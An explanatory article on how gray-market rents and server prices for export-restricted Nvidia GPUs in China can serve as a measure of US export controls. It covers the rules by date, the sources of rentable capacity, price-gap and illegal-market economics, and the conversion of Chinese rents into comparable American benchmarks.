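# Gray-market rental prices of restricted GPUs as a measure of export controls

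## What are restricted GPUs, and how do Chinese customers rent them?

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time officials have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Chinese companies still use large numbers of these chips. They bought some before the rules took effect, buy others from brokers who deal in smuggled hardware, and use many more remotely in other countries. Much of this computing power is for rent by the hour, month or year. Analysts can compare these rents with American rents for the same chips to estimate roughly how much the controls have raised the price of computing power for Chinese firms.

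Restricted GPUs are AI processors that US rules bar from sale to China without a license. The gray market is trade in these chips outside the maker's authorized channels.

### The chips and the servers

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were first made to draw images on a screen. They do many simple calculations at once, which suits AI because AI models mainly multiply large grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the field, adapted GPUs for data centers. Since 2016, Nvidia has built most of its data-center GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor much faster than the cheaper memory on a gaming card. Memory speed matters because it has lagged behind processing power. The processing power of these GPUs at 16-bit precision doubled every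 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

A large model does not fit in the memory of one GPU, so several GPUs share it and constantly exchange results. Nvidia connects them with its own fast link, NVLink, usually eight to a machine. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* describes the DGX B300 as a system of eight GPUs from the Blackwell generation. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the machine has about 2,300. People who sell or rent out these servers usually quote a price for the whole machine. A buyer in the United States paid about $550,000 for a server with eight B300s in April 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Standard.

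Nearly all the price reports concern Nvidia's chips. In that story, Nvidia had 55 percent of the Chinese market and AMD, its American rival, had 4 percent. The table below lists models that recur throughout the evidence on prices. Their histories come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. The launch years of the A100 and H100 come from the same agency's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*.

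| Chip | What it is | Position under US rules for China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Nvidia's leading AI chips of 2020 and 2022 | On the control list since October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Versions of the A100 and H100 for China, with slower links between GPUs | Legal to sell until the October 2023 rule took effect |
| H20 | A cut-down H100 for China, with fast memory | License needed since April 2025; some granted since that summer |
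| H200 | A later and stronger chip of the H100's generation | Presumption of refusal until January 2026, case-by-case review since |
| B200, B300 | The Blackwell generation | Presumption of refusal |

### The rules, by date

- October 2022: The Commerce Department put advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, on its control list. The chip controls took effect on October 21, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022); the bureau, BIS for short, is the department's export-control agency. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. On the A800 it cut the speed of the NVLink connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.
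- October 2023: BIS rewrote the thresholds so that they covered the A800 and H800 too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on November 17. It also extended the license requirement to more countries, and to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent wherever the chips were going. Nvidia's answer was the H20.
- April 2025: Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the government had told it on April 9 that the H20 needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD's MI308 came under the same restriction, as Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported. (The Congressional Research Service dates the H20 control to May, but the company's own filing is the better evidence.)
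- July and August 2025: The US government reversed itself and approved H20 sales, on terms that gave it 15 percent of the proceeds.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

A chip qualifies under the January 2026 rule if its total processing performance is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Reuters reports that the B300 performs 14,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, which gives a total processing performance of about 56,000, so Blackwell chips of that class are well over the 21,000 limit.

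An H200 license comes with several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. The license also restricts renting. The applicant must list remote users in China and a handful of other countries, and the data center that receives the chips must screen its customers and keep unauthorized ones out.

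### Four sources of rentable capacity

Some of the chips in Chinese data centers arrived legally before a ban. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model it released in May 2024 on A100s stockpiled before October 2022, according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank. It trained its better-known R1 model on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. When companies asked for longer notice of the 2022 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Among the chips for which the sources give dollar figures, the H20 has the highest total. China imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the license requirement, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing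 power. These chips age, and new rules keep their owners from replacing them with the same model.

Licensed exports should have become a second large source of chips for China, but so far they have not. After the US government approved the H20, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about it and restricted imports. Both governments approved the H200, but it had still not shipped in April 2026 because they disagreed over the conditions. Nvidia later made limited shipments but had stopped them by November 20, according to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that Chinese regulators approve foreign chips selectively, and reportedly make some approvals depend on the buyer also taking a minimum share of domestic chips. Because the Chinese government can cause a shortage of licensed chips as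 much as the US government can, high rents are harder to attribute to US controls alone.

The gray market supplies the chips that neither stockpiles nor licenses provide. In Epoch AI's account, chips leave legitimate supply outside China, which Epoch calls diversion, and brokers inside China then resell them. Some end users arrange the import themselves, but Epoch's median guess is that 82 percent of the volume passes through brokers. Epoch's range for the total through 2025 is equivalent to the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. A US prosecution of people linked to the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 tightened the supply.

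The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers transfers within a foreign country, by foreigners as well as Americans. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of refusal for such transfers, even for the H200. A broker in Shenzhen who sells a smuggled server to a company across town may therefore be breaking American law. Chinese law generally does not forbid the sale of chips under US export control, so sellers can advertise. Epoch cites 2024 newspaper investigations, one of which found more than 70 distributors and another nearly 100 shops, though the reporters spoke to only 25 and 11 of them, respectively. Outsiders have prices to study because this resale market is open, which also means that most of those prices are asking prices.

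The remaining source is data centers outside China. A customer in Beijing sends its data and programs over the network to a site in, say, Malaysia, and gets the results back, so the chips never enter China. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and ByteDance and Alibaba are seeking similar long leases. Most of these sites run chips such as the B300 that the tenants could not legally import. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited this kind of access, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. As of April 2026, Epoch described the practice as generally legal, subject to end-use checks and sanctions screening. In November 2026, a new US rule began requiring licenses to supply foreign data centers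 that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Rents for machines abroad belong in a separate category from gray-market rents because the owner bought the hardware through normal channels at roughly the normal price. Any extra a Chinese tenant pays reflects screening and risk rather than the cost of smuggling.

### Landlords and contracts

Chinese customers rent from three kinds of provider. Large Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, use computing time themselves and also sell it to other companies. Small cloud companies, many of them obscure, offer a few server models at low prices. Data-center owners, mostly outside China, buy GPUs to rent out in bulk. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* mentions operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among those affected by the November rule.

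Gray-market hardware seems easiest to rent from small Chinese clouds. In September 2024 the Financial Times found four of them renting out eight-GPU A100 servers for less than American providers charged, while Alibaba and ByteDance charged several times as much as the small clouds. TechRadar's *Report claims renting slower Nvidia AI GPUs is cheaper in China*, which relays the findings, takes the higher rates as a sign that the big firms avoid smuggled chips. That may be right, but the inference is weak. The big Chinese clouds' rates were close to those of Amazon's cloud in the United States, where there is no need to smuggle chips, so large clouds could simply charge more.

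Contracts differ mainly in length. On-demand customers rent by the hour and can stop at any time, so the provider bears the risk that the machine will sit idle. A term contract fixes the rent for months or years. In April 2026, Reuters' sources said a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, which they described as short-term. Leases abroad are larger and longer, and can cover clusters of thousands of GPUs. An hourly rate from a small cloud is therefore not directly comparable to a monthly rate on a one-year contract, even for the same chip.

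### Why firms rent, and what they go without

AI companies everywhere rent GPUs, because training a model takes a great deal of computing power for a limited time, and a company that leases a cluster does not have to raise the capital for it or find a building with enough electricity. Tang and Tran point out that owning can be cheaper, is more predictable to operate, and does not leave a company dependent on access conditions that a cloud provider or a government may change.

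The Reuters sources said that many technology firms in China also avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. If a small cloud provider owns a gray-market server, the large company using it has a bill for computing services and no restricted asset in its accounts. It is unclear how much legal protection this gives, and the sources described a fear rather than any ruling. Chinese officials have also reportedly cautioned firms against buying foreign chips unless they strictly need them. Some companies looked at renting in 2026 only after server prices had risen beyond what they could pay. Renting does not avoid those prices altogether, because a provider that paid a gray-market price has to recover it from its customers.

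Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and warned that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" as systems grow larger and more complex. Nvidia has its own reasons for saying so, since it wants to show US officials that it takes diversion seriously. Still, an eight-GPU server is complicated, and when one fails, the landlord has to find parts and a repairer without Nvidia's help. If that takes two weeks, the tenant loses two weeks of work. It is not clear who bears that loss under the 190,000-yuan rent.

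## What can a price gap reveal about a control?

Providers who rent out gray-market servers pass on what they paid for them, so rents in China depend partly on the cost of getting the hardware there. Economists estimate such costs by comparing a good's price on the two sides of a trade barrier. The price gap is a reasonable guide to how much extra buyers pay because of the barrier, but a much poorer guide to how many goods the barrier keeps out.

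### The price-gap method

Ferrantino (2006), in *Quantifying the Trade and Economic Effects of Non-Tariff Measures*, a survey for the OECD, describes how analysts apply the method to import quotas and similar rules. They take the difference between a good's price in the protected market and its price elsewhere, then subtract everything that would separate the two prices anyway, such as freight, insurance, taxes, ordinary dealers' margins and differences in quality. The remainder is their estimate of how much the barrier adds to the price. Economists often express it as the tariff that would have raised the price by the same amount. In an example from *Macro-analysis of the trade effects of non-tariff measures*, part of a guide by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, a product that would cost 100 without the barrier costs 105 with it, so the barrier is equivalent to a 5 percent tariff.

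In an invented example, a broker in Shenzhen sells an eight-GPU server for $850,000, and the same machine costs $500,000 in the United States, so the raw sale-price gap is 1.7. Freight and insurance cost $10,000, Chinese import taxes come to $65,000, and a legal dealer would have kept $25,000. The control accounts for the remaining $250,000, so the gap due to the control is 1.5. Attributing the full $350,000 difference to the control would overstate its effect by 40 percent.

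Rent also covers electricity, space and staff, which cost the landlord the same however the server was obtained. The same $250,000 therefore changes the rent by a smaller percentage than it changes the sale price.

### What a smuggler has to recover

If anyone willing to take the risk can enter the trade, more people enter when the price in China is higher than the full cost of bringing in one more server, and some quit when it is lower. Entry pushes the price down and exit pushes it up, so the gap between the prices inside and outside China settles near the cost of evading the control for the last server brought in.

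Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked this out for drugs. In their model an illegal good costs more than a legal one because sellers spend money on avoiding detection, because the authorities confiscate some of the goods, and because the sellers they catch pay a penalty. The avoidance spending includes the inefficiency of working in secret and the lack of a court to enforce contracts. Rearranged slightly, their formula for the price is

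P = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

where c is the legal cost of a unit, A is avoidance spending per unit, p is the probability that the authorities catch the unit, and F is the penalty when they do. The division by 1 − p is there because the units that get through have to pay for the ones that do not. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, compare enforcement to a tax for this reason: if police seize a third of all drugs, suppliers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and pass on the cost.

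Suppose that for a server, c = $500,000, A = $100,000, p = 10 percent and F = $750,000. The price is then $675,000 / 0.9 = $750,000. Of the $250,000 premium, $100,000 pays for avoidance, about $67,000 for confiscated servers and about $83,000 for expected penalties.

A middleman's margin may only compensate for the risk of being caught. If a seller buys servers for $600,000 each, sells them for $750,000 and is caught on one in ten, the nine successful sales earn $1.35 million in total. The seller loses the same amount on the tenth, through the $600,000 outlay and a $750,000 penalty. In 2025 sellers could make more than $100,000 on a server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. Without knowing the risk they ran, we can't tell from that figure whether the trade was especially profitable.

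The risk is hard to quantify. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging the diversion of more than $300 million of servers to China, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for authorizing chips over mobile networks. In August 2025 prosecutors had charged two other people over exports that allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. In both cases investigators pieced the trade together from shipping and payment records long after the first shipments. If enforcement mostly works this way, traders lose few servers in transit and are deterred mainly by the penalty. A trader who expects to be prosecuted in three years, if at all, will probably add less to the price than one who expects to lose the next shipment.

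Without Nvidia's warranty and support, some sellers may arrange repairs and spare parts themselves, an expense that is part of A and raises the price. If the buyer goes without support instead, the price does not include the loss. To account for such losses, Becker and his co-authors add the costs that fall on users to the market price and call the sum the full price. Suppose a buyer would pay $50,000 to avoid both the missing warranty and the fear of US sanctions. Sellers still charge $750,000, but buyers act as though the price were $800,000, so the measured gap understates the burden on them.

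### The rectangle and the triangle

How much does the premium cost Chinese firms in total? That depends on how many servers they would have bought without it. Suppose that at $500,000 each they would buy 10,000 a year, and that every extra $50,000 on the price leads them to buy 1,000 fewer. Their demand is then

Q = 20,000 − 0.02P

with P in dollars. On a graph with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal one, demand is a straight line sloping down to the right. Supply without the control is a flat line at $500,000, because Chinese buyers are assumed not to move the world price. With an evasion cost of $250,000 per server, the flat line moves up to $750,000 and meets the demand line at 5,000 servers.

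Firms still buy those 5,000 servers and overpay by $250,000 for each, a total of $1.25 billion a year. On the graph, this overpayment is the area of a rectangle $250,000 high and 5,000 servers wide.

Firms also lose what they would have gained from the other 5,000 servers, which are never bought. A firm that valued a server at $740,000 would have gained $240,000 by buying it at $500,000, while a firm that valued one at $510,000 would have gained only $10,000. Along a straight demand line, the average lost gain is half of $250,000, or $125,000. Across 5,000 servers, that comes to $625 million, the area of the triangle to the right of the rectangle. Adding the rectangle brings Chinese firms' total loss to $1.875 billion a year.

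The rectangle, the price gap times the quantity sold, is a loss to Chinese buyers whoever receives it. If anyone can enter the smuggling trade, smugglers use it up on evading the control, confiscated goods and penalties. If only a few people have the right connections, they keep some of it as profit. Some can also go to a government, as with Washington's share of licensed H20 sales.

Officials who want to limit China's AI capacity presumably care most about the 5,000 servers that never arrive. That number came from an assumed demand line and can't be worked out from the price gap of 1.5 alone.

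### The same gap with different demand

Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity demanded when the price rises by 1 percent. In the example it was −1 at the starting price. The table compares that case with two other straight demand lines that also start from 10,000 servers at $500,000. The evasion cost is $250,000 in every case, so the gap is always 1.5.

| Elasticity at the starting price | Servers bought at $750,000 | Rectangle | Triangle | Total spending on servers |
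|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7,500 | $1.88 billion | $0.31 billion | $5.63 billion |
| −1 | 5,000 | $1.25 billion | $0.63 billion | $3.75 billion |
| −1.5 | 2,500 | $0.63 billion | $0.94 billion | $1.88 billion |

A control that produces a gap of 1.5 may thus keep out a quarter of the servers or three quarters of them. These exact figures assume a straight-line demand curve. If elasticity instead stayed constant as the price rose, firms would buy about 8,200 servers with an elasticity of −0.5 and about 5,400 with −1.5, a smaller but still large difference.

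Spending without the control was $5 billion. When demand responds weakly to price, firms spend more on servers in total under the control, even though they get fewer. Becker and his co-authors show that in such a market tougher enforcement draws more resources into smuggling. They put the elasticity of demand for drugs at about −0.5.

Nobody has a comparably good estimate of how demand for restricted GPUs responds to price. A reader commenting on Hwang (2026), in *The economics of compute export controls*, objected that outsiders know very little about how readily buyers substitute one chip for another, or about how many chips smugglers bring in. A company training a frontier model has few alternatives to thousands of Blackwell chips, which suggests a weak response to price. But The Standard reported that some firms priced out of B300 servers in 2026 considered renting, which suggests a stronger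 one. Demand for servers to own is probably more elastic than demand for computing power, because a firm that doesn't own a server can still use one in another country.

### Small gaps, large gaps

A small gap can mean that the control is easy to evade. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, found reports that smuggled chips in 2024 arrived within weeks and cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States. BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. In the formula above, p and F were probably close to zero, so the premium would have covered little besides the cost of avoidance.

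But a small gap can also appear when smuggling is expensive and nobody needs to do it. Suppose the evasion cost is still $250,000, demand follows the first line, and owners of servers that arrived before the ban put 3,000 of them up for sale during the year. Buyers want 5,000 at $750,000, so smugglers bring in the other 2,000 and the gap stays at 1.5. If owners put up 8,000, the market price falls to $600,000 and the gap to 1.2, which makes smuggling unprofitable. If they put up 12,000, the price falls to $400,000 and the gap to 0.8, provided that the owners cannot easily sell abroad. The cost of evasion is the same in all three cases, but once smuggling stops, the gap gives only a lower bound on that cost.

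Weak demand lowers a chip's price, just as plentiful stock does. If buyers want newer chips, old ones pile up and their price drops, perhaps below the American price. This may be why A100 servers were cheap to rent in China in September 2024, so the low rents are weak evidence that A100s were easy to smuggle at the time. Similarly, Ferrantino writes that an import quota should produce no price gap if importers do not fill it, although he adds that a gap can open when the quota is 80 or 90 percent full and importers are unsure of getting the last licenses.

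Large gaps are no easier to interpret, because a crackdown and a surge in demand can produce the same gap. In the earlier example, firms buy 5,000 smuggled servers a year at $750,000 each. If a crackdown raises the evasion cost from $250,000 to $400,000, the price rises to $900,000, a gap of 1.8, and firms buy 2,000 servers. Suppose instead that enforcement stays the same but firms want 3,000 more servers a year at every price. Brokers cannot find more servers immediately, so the quantity stays at 5,000 and buyers bid the price up to $900,000, which is also a gap of 1.8. Over the following months, the high price attracts more smugglers, the price drifts back to $750,000, and firms end up buying 8,000 servers a year.

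An observer who sees only the price could not tell these two scenarios apart, at least for the first few months, even though China gets 2,000 servers a year in one and eventually 8,000 in the other.

### When a change in the gap is evidence about enforcement

A wider price gap is a sign of tighter enforcement only if demand in China, prices outside China and the supply of substitutes have stayed roughly the same. UNCTAD notes a general version of this problem in trade research, where estimates made after a measure takes effect do not separate the shift in supply from the shift in demand.

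Demand was not constant in the spring of 2026. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* attributed the jump in B300 prices to a smuggling crackdown amid a rush to secure the best chips, and the people Reuters interviewed also blamed both the crackdown and the rush.

Changes in the world price distort the gap even when enforcement stays the same. Suppose the American price of the server rises from $500,000 to $600,000 while A, p and F stay as they were. The formula gives a Chinese price of about $861,000. The ratio of the Chinese price to the American one falls from 1.50 to 1.44, which suggests that evasion has become easier, but the difference in dollars rises from $250,000 to $261,000, which suggests that it has become harder. Caulkins and Reuter describe a similar dispute about drugs, over whether a rise in the import price adds a fixed sum or a fixed percentage to the retail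 price, and they consider it unresolved. It seems safest to look at both measures and to distrust small movements in either.

The premium on smuggled chips can also depend on whether buyers expect a legal substitute. The H20 ban of April 2025 pushed buyers toward the gray market. Tom's Hardware reported that this market quieted down after Nvidia said in July that Washington would soon license the H20. Epoch AI also thinks the news reduced demand for smuggled chips, though it could not tell whether demand recovered when China restricted H20 imports. A lower premium on B200 servers that July would have been poor evidence of lax enforcement, since some buyers were presumably waiting for a legal chip.

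Data on quantities would help a great deal in distinguishing a crackdown from a surge in demand, because a crackdown reduces the number of servers that arrive, whereas a surge in demand leaves it unchanged or raises it. For ordinary trade, Cadot, Gourdon and van Tongeren's *Estimating Ad Valorem Equivalents of Non-Tariff Measures* separates higher trade costs from stronger demand by estimating effects on both prices and volumes. For smuggled GPUs, however, quantities are the least certain part of the evidence. The top of Epoch AI's range for the total smuggled through 2025 is more than five times the bottom.

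Another possible check is the price of chips that are legal in China. If it rises too, the cause might be demand, but a crackdown on smuggling also raises it by sending buyers to legal chips. Timing is probably more useful. If the Chinese price of restricted chips jumps within days of a major smuggling arrest while American prices hold steady, demand is an unlikely explanation, because it usually builds over months. Even then, the jump shows only how hard it was to replace the lost supply at short notice. It takes longer to see whether other smugglers will replace it.

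Enforcement can also tighten without changing the price gap. Suppose one group of smugglers can bring in 3,000 servers a year at an evasion cost of $150,000 per server, while everyone else pays $250,000. The others still set the price at $750,000, and the first group earns an extra $300 million a year. If investigators raise that group's cost to $240,000, the group's extra earnings fall to $30 million, but the price and the number of servers stay the same. Becker and his co-authors conclude that costly enforcement does more good when aimed at suppliers who barely break even.

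### Why a higher gap also rewards smuggling

Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government writing in a personal capacity, argues that the larger the price difference a barrier creates, the greater the incentive to get around it. Epoch AI also writes that tightening the controls in October 2023 increased the incentive to smuggle. This looks like a paradox, because enforcement is supposed to raise the cost of evasion, and a higher cost widens the price gap that encourages evasion.

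Suppose the chance of being caught doubles from 10 to 20 percent, with nothing else changed. Under the formula, the price rises from $750,000 to $937,500, and on the first demand line the number of servers smuggled falls by three quarters, from 5,000 to 1,250. The profit for a smuggler who escapes more than doubles, from $150,000 to $337,500 per server, but the average smuggler still breaks even because the larger reward only compensates for the larger risk. Becker and his co-authors make the same point about drug dealers, arguing that harsher punishment leaves expected profits unchanged but increases the profits of those who avoid arrest.

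The example is worse for enforcers if demand is less elastic. With a starting elasticity of −0.5, firms would still buy 5,625 servers at $937,500. The total premium they pay over the American price would rise from about $1.9 billion to about $2.5 billion a year, and smugglers could spend part of it on better concealment. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement. BIS can respond by making each shipment more expensive to disguise. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that smugglers could evade any single check it proposes, but that the costs of evasion compound when exporters and officials use several together.

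The incentive to smuggle grows when the price gap widens and the risk does not. This can happen when demand surges or when another chip is banned, because buyers who could once get that chip legally move to the gray market and bid up prices there. The people who gain most are those who run less risk than the typical smuggler and, for a while, those who wrongly think they do. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that in November 2026 a Washington Post reporter got quotes for B300 servers at five to six times the American price by asking around a Shenzhen market. Servers can be both very expensive and easy to find because the high price attracts suppliers and few buyers can pay it.

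Hwang would rather governments charge for exports than forbid them, since a charge leaves less money for smugglers. He thinks the 25 percent surcharge on H200 sales that the White House announced in January 2026 is a step in the right direction, but far too small to matter beside the premium on restricted chips. He seems to get the mechanism slightly wrong. If every Chinese firm could buy an H200 legally for 25 percent more than an American firm pays, no one would pay a broker more than that, however strong the demand. A larger premium on the H200 can last only if something limits the legal quantity, such as the cap on shipments or Beijing's own restrictions on imports.

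## How are rents and server prices compared across markets?

Prices are hard to compare because they are quoted differently in each market. Chinese providers usually quote rents in yuan per eight-GPU server per month, while American providers charge in dollars per GPU-hour. To calculate a rent gap, an analyst has to convert both rents to the same unit and then do the harder job of checking that the two contracts provide the same thing.

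### From yuan per month to dollars per GPU-hour

A year has 8,760 hours, so an average month has 730, and a server with eight GPUs supplies 8 × 730 = 5,840 GPU-hours a month. The conversion is therefore

dollars per GPU-hour = yuan per server per month / (8 × 730 × yuan per dollar)

A rent of 100,000 yuan a month comes to 17.1 yuan per GPU-hour, or $2.45 at 7 yuan to the dollar.

Some publishers use a 30-day month, which makes the hourly price 1.4 percent higher than a 730-hour month would. For example, *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts*, a bulletin from the Chinese price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, converts 38,000 yuan a month for an eight-GPU server to 6.6 yuan per GPU-hour, which implies 720 hours. The exchange rate matters more. The Standard converted 7 million yuan to $1 million in April 2026, while the figures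 in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) imply 6.67 yuan to the dollar that November. At the November rate, the same rent in yuan is 5 percent higher in dollars.

A monthly rent also covers hours when the tenant has no work for the machine. If the server in the example is busy 60 percent of the time, each hour of use costs $4.08.

### What has to match

The first step in comparing prices is to match the chip model, because rents differ widely between models. In October 2026 Shanghai Metals Market put the average rent of an A100 server in the Yangtze River Delta at 39,000 yuan a month, and reported an offer of H200 servers in the northwest at 132,000. A report that mentions only "Nvidia servers" can't be used for comparison.

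Rents can differ widely even for the same model. In September 2026 a data center in southwest China offered sixteen H20 servers at 53,000 yuan a month. Shanghai Metals Market reported quotes of 46,000 and 39,000 yuan for the same model in east China at the time. The highest rent is 1.36 times the lowest, though the chip, the country and the US rules are the same. An analyst who compared the 53,000-yuan offer with the foreign rent for a more basic server could easily mistake the difference for an effect of export controls.

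Several things other than the chip can separate two quotes:

- **Networking.** The southwestern servers had four 400-gigabit network cards each, which suits them to training. Companies train large models on many linked servers, whereas a single server can often answer users' queries alone. Rents for scattered machines are a poor guide to the price of a cluster.
- **Contract length.** In the third quarter of 2024 an H100 cost $3.45 per GPU-hour on demand in the American market and $2.15 to $2.45 on a one-year contract, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a web page that also carries price tables. If a Chinese one-year rent were identical to the American one, comparing it with the American on-demand rate would produce a false discount of about a third.
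- **Power and space.** The 53,000 yuan included electricity and a place in the rack, but bandwidth cost extra. Some Chinese quotes leave out the rack as well.
- **Tax.** That offer included 6 percent tax, while Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM-A100-80G-Multi-GPU Node-PRD-Monthly Reserved*, a rent series for the Pearl River Delta, includes 13 percent value-added tax. American quotes normally exclude sales tax, and many Chinese companies can reclaim VAT, so the fairest comparison is usually before tax.
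- **Payment.** The SemiAnalysis tables assume that tenants pay 25 percent in advance on contracts of three months or more. The southwestern landlord wanted a deposit of one month's rent, then payment monthly. A tenant who pays early is in effect lending the landlord money, and should get a lower rent in return.
- **Uptime.** If a server works 90 percent of the time and the landlord gives no refund for the rest, the tenant should divide the rent by 0.9. This adjustment may matter most for gray-market machines, which Nvidia does not repair, but quotes rarely mention it.

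### How American benchmarks work

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, publishes two American benchmarks for the H100 that are easy to confuse.

The first is a monthly index of one-year contracts, described in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The firm surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. It reports the 25th to 75th percentile range and checks it against transaction records and deals it arranges itself. For March 2026 the range was $2.00 to $2.70, and the headline figure of $2.35 is the midpoint.

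SemiAnalysis publishes the second, the composite index, every hour. It collects prices from large clouds, neoclouds, marketplaces and brokers' sites, reduces each provider to one price per hour, and takes an average that gives large clouds more weight. The system rejects any input that jumps implausibly far in one step. When a provider's price is missing, it reuses the last one for a limited time, so that the average does not move just because the sample changed. Only the H100 composite also includes SemiAnalysis's contract survey, while the A100 and B200 composites use just the prices collected online.

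Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year index rose 38 percent, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the H100 composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80. SemiAnalysis's account of the market helps explain the difference. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so rising demand first leads to higher utilization, and posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. By February, on-demand H100s were sold out. A composite that relies on posted prices can therefore stay flat through a shortage.

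The one-year index is the better choice for comparison with Chinese monthly rents, but it leaves out the four- and five-year deals in which AI companies reserve very large clusters. These deals make up a large share of the neocloud market. The index also covers only one chip. SemiAnalysis shares its contract rents for the B300, the chip at the center of the 2026 price reports, only with paying clients. The firm also helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, which gives it some commercial interest in the market it measures but also access to prices that never appear online.

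Other companies run similar trackers. Silicon Data, a New York startup, has an H100 rental index on the Bloomberg terminal, and the exchange operator CME plans to base futures contracts on it. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that an extended review by the American futures regulator has pushed the launch of these contracts into 2027.

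In China, Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) began publishing daily rent indexes by chip, region and lease term in July 2026. According to SMM's *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026), these combine transactions with public listings, and a separate series covers listing prices alone. SMM added a composite index in September. Its *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) defines the standard contract as a lease of a whole server for at least one month, with delivery within two weeks. The price includes VAT and power for the GPUs but excludes maintenance.

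On November 20 the composite stood at 16.535 yuan (about $2.48) per H100-equivalent hour. The basket also contains Huawei's Ascend 910B, which is Chinese; the H20, much of which entered China legally; and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, so this figure is not the gray-market rent of an H100. The composite is better evidence of what computing power costs in China overall than of the premium on any restricted chip.

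### H100 rents in spring 2026

In spring 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cited a report by the Chinese outlet Cailian Press. In that report, a source at a server company said H100 rents had reached roughly 80,000 to 90,000 yuan, including the cost of the rack.

The article does not give the period or say outright that the 85,000 yuan rent is for a whole server, but a monthly rent per server is the only reading that makes sense. A yearly rent per server would come to only about 17 cents per GPU-hour, while a monthly rent per GPU would come to over $16. In July a supplier in Inner Mongolia offered 64 H100 servers for lease at a similar price, 80,000 yuan, which the prospective tenant thought high, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026). The 85,000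 yuan rent also lies between the monthly rents for the older A100 and the newer H200.

Dividing by 5,840 gives 13.7 to 15.4 yuan per GPU-hour, or $1.96 to $2.20 at 7 yuan to the dollar. The table compares the middle of the range, 85,000 yuan, which works out to $2.08 per GPU-hour, with each American benchmark for March 2026.

| American benchmark for the H100 | Dollars per GPU-hour | Rent gap |
|---|---|---|
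| One-year contract, 25th percentile | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| One-year contract, midpoint | 2.35 | 0.88 |
| One-year contract, 75th percentile | 2.70 | 0.77 |
| Composite index | 2.80 | 0.74 |

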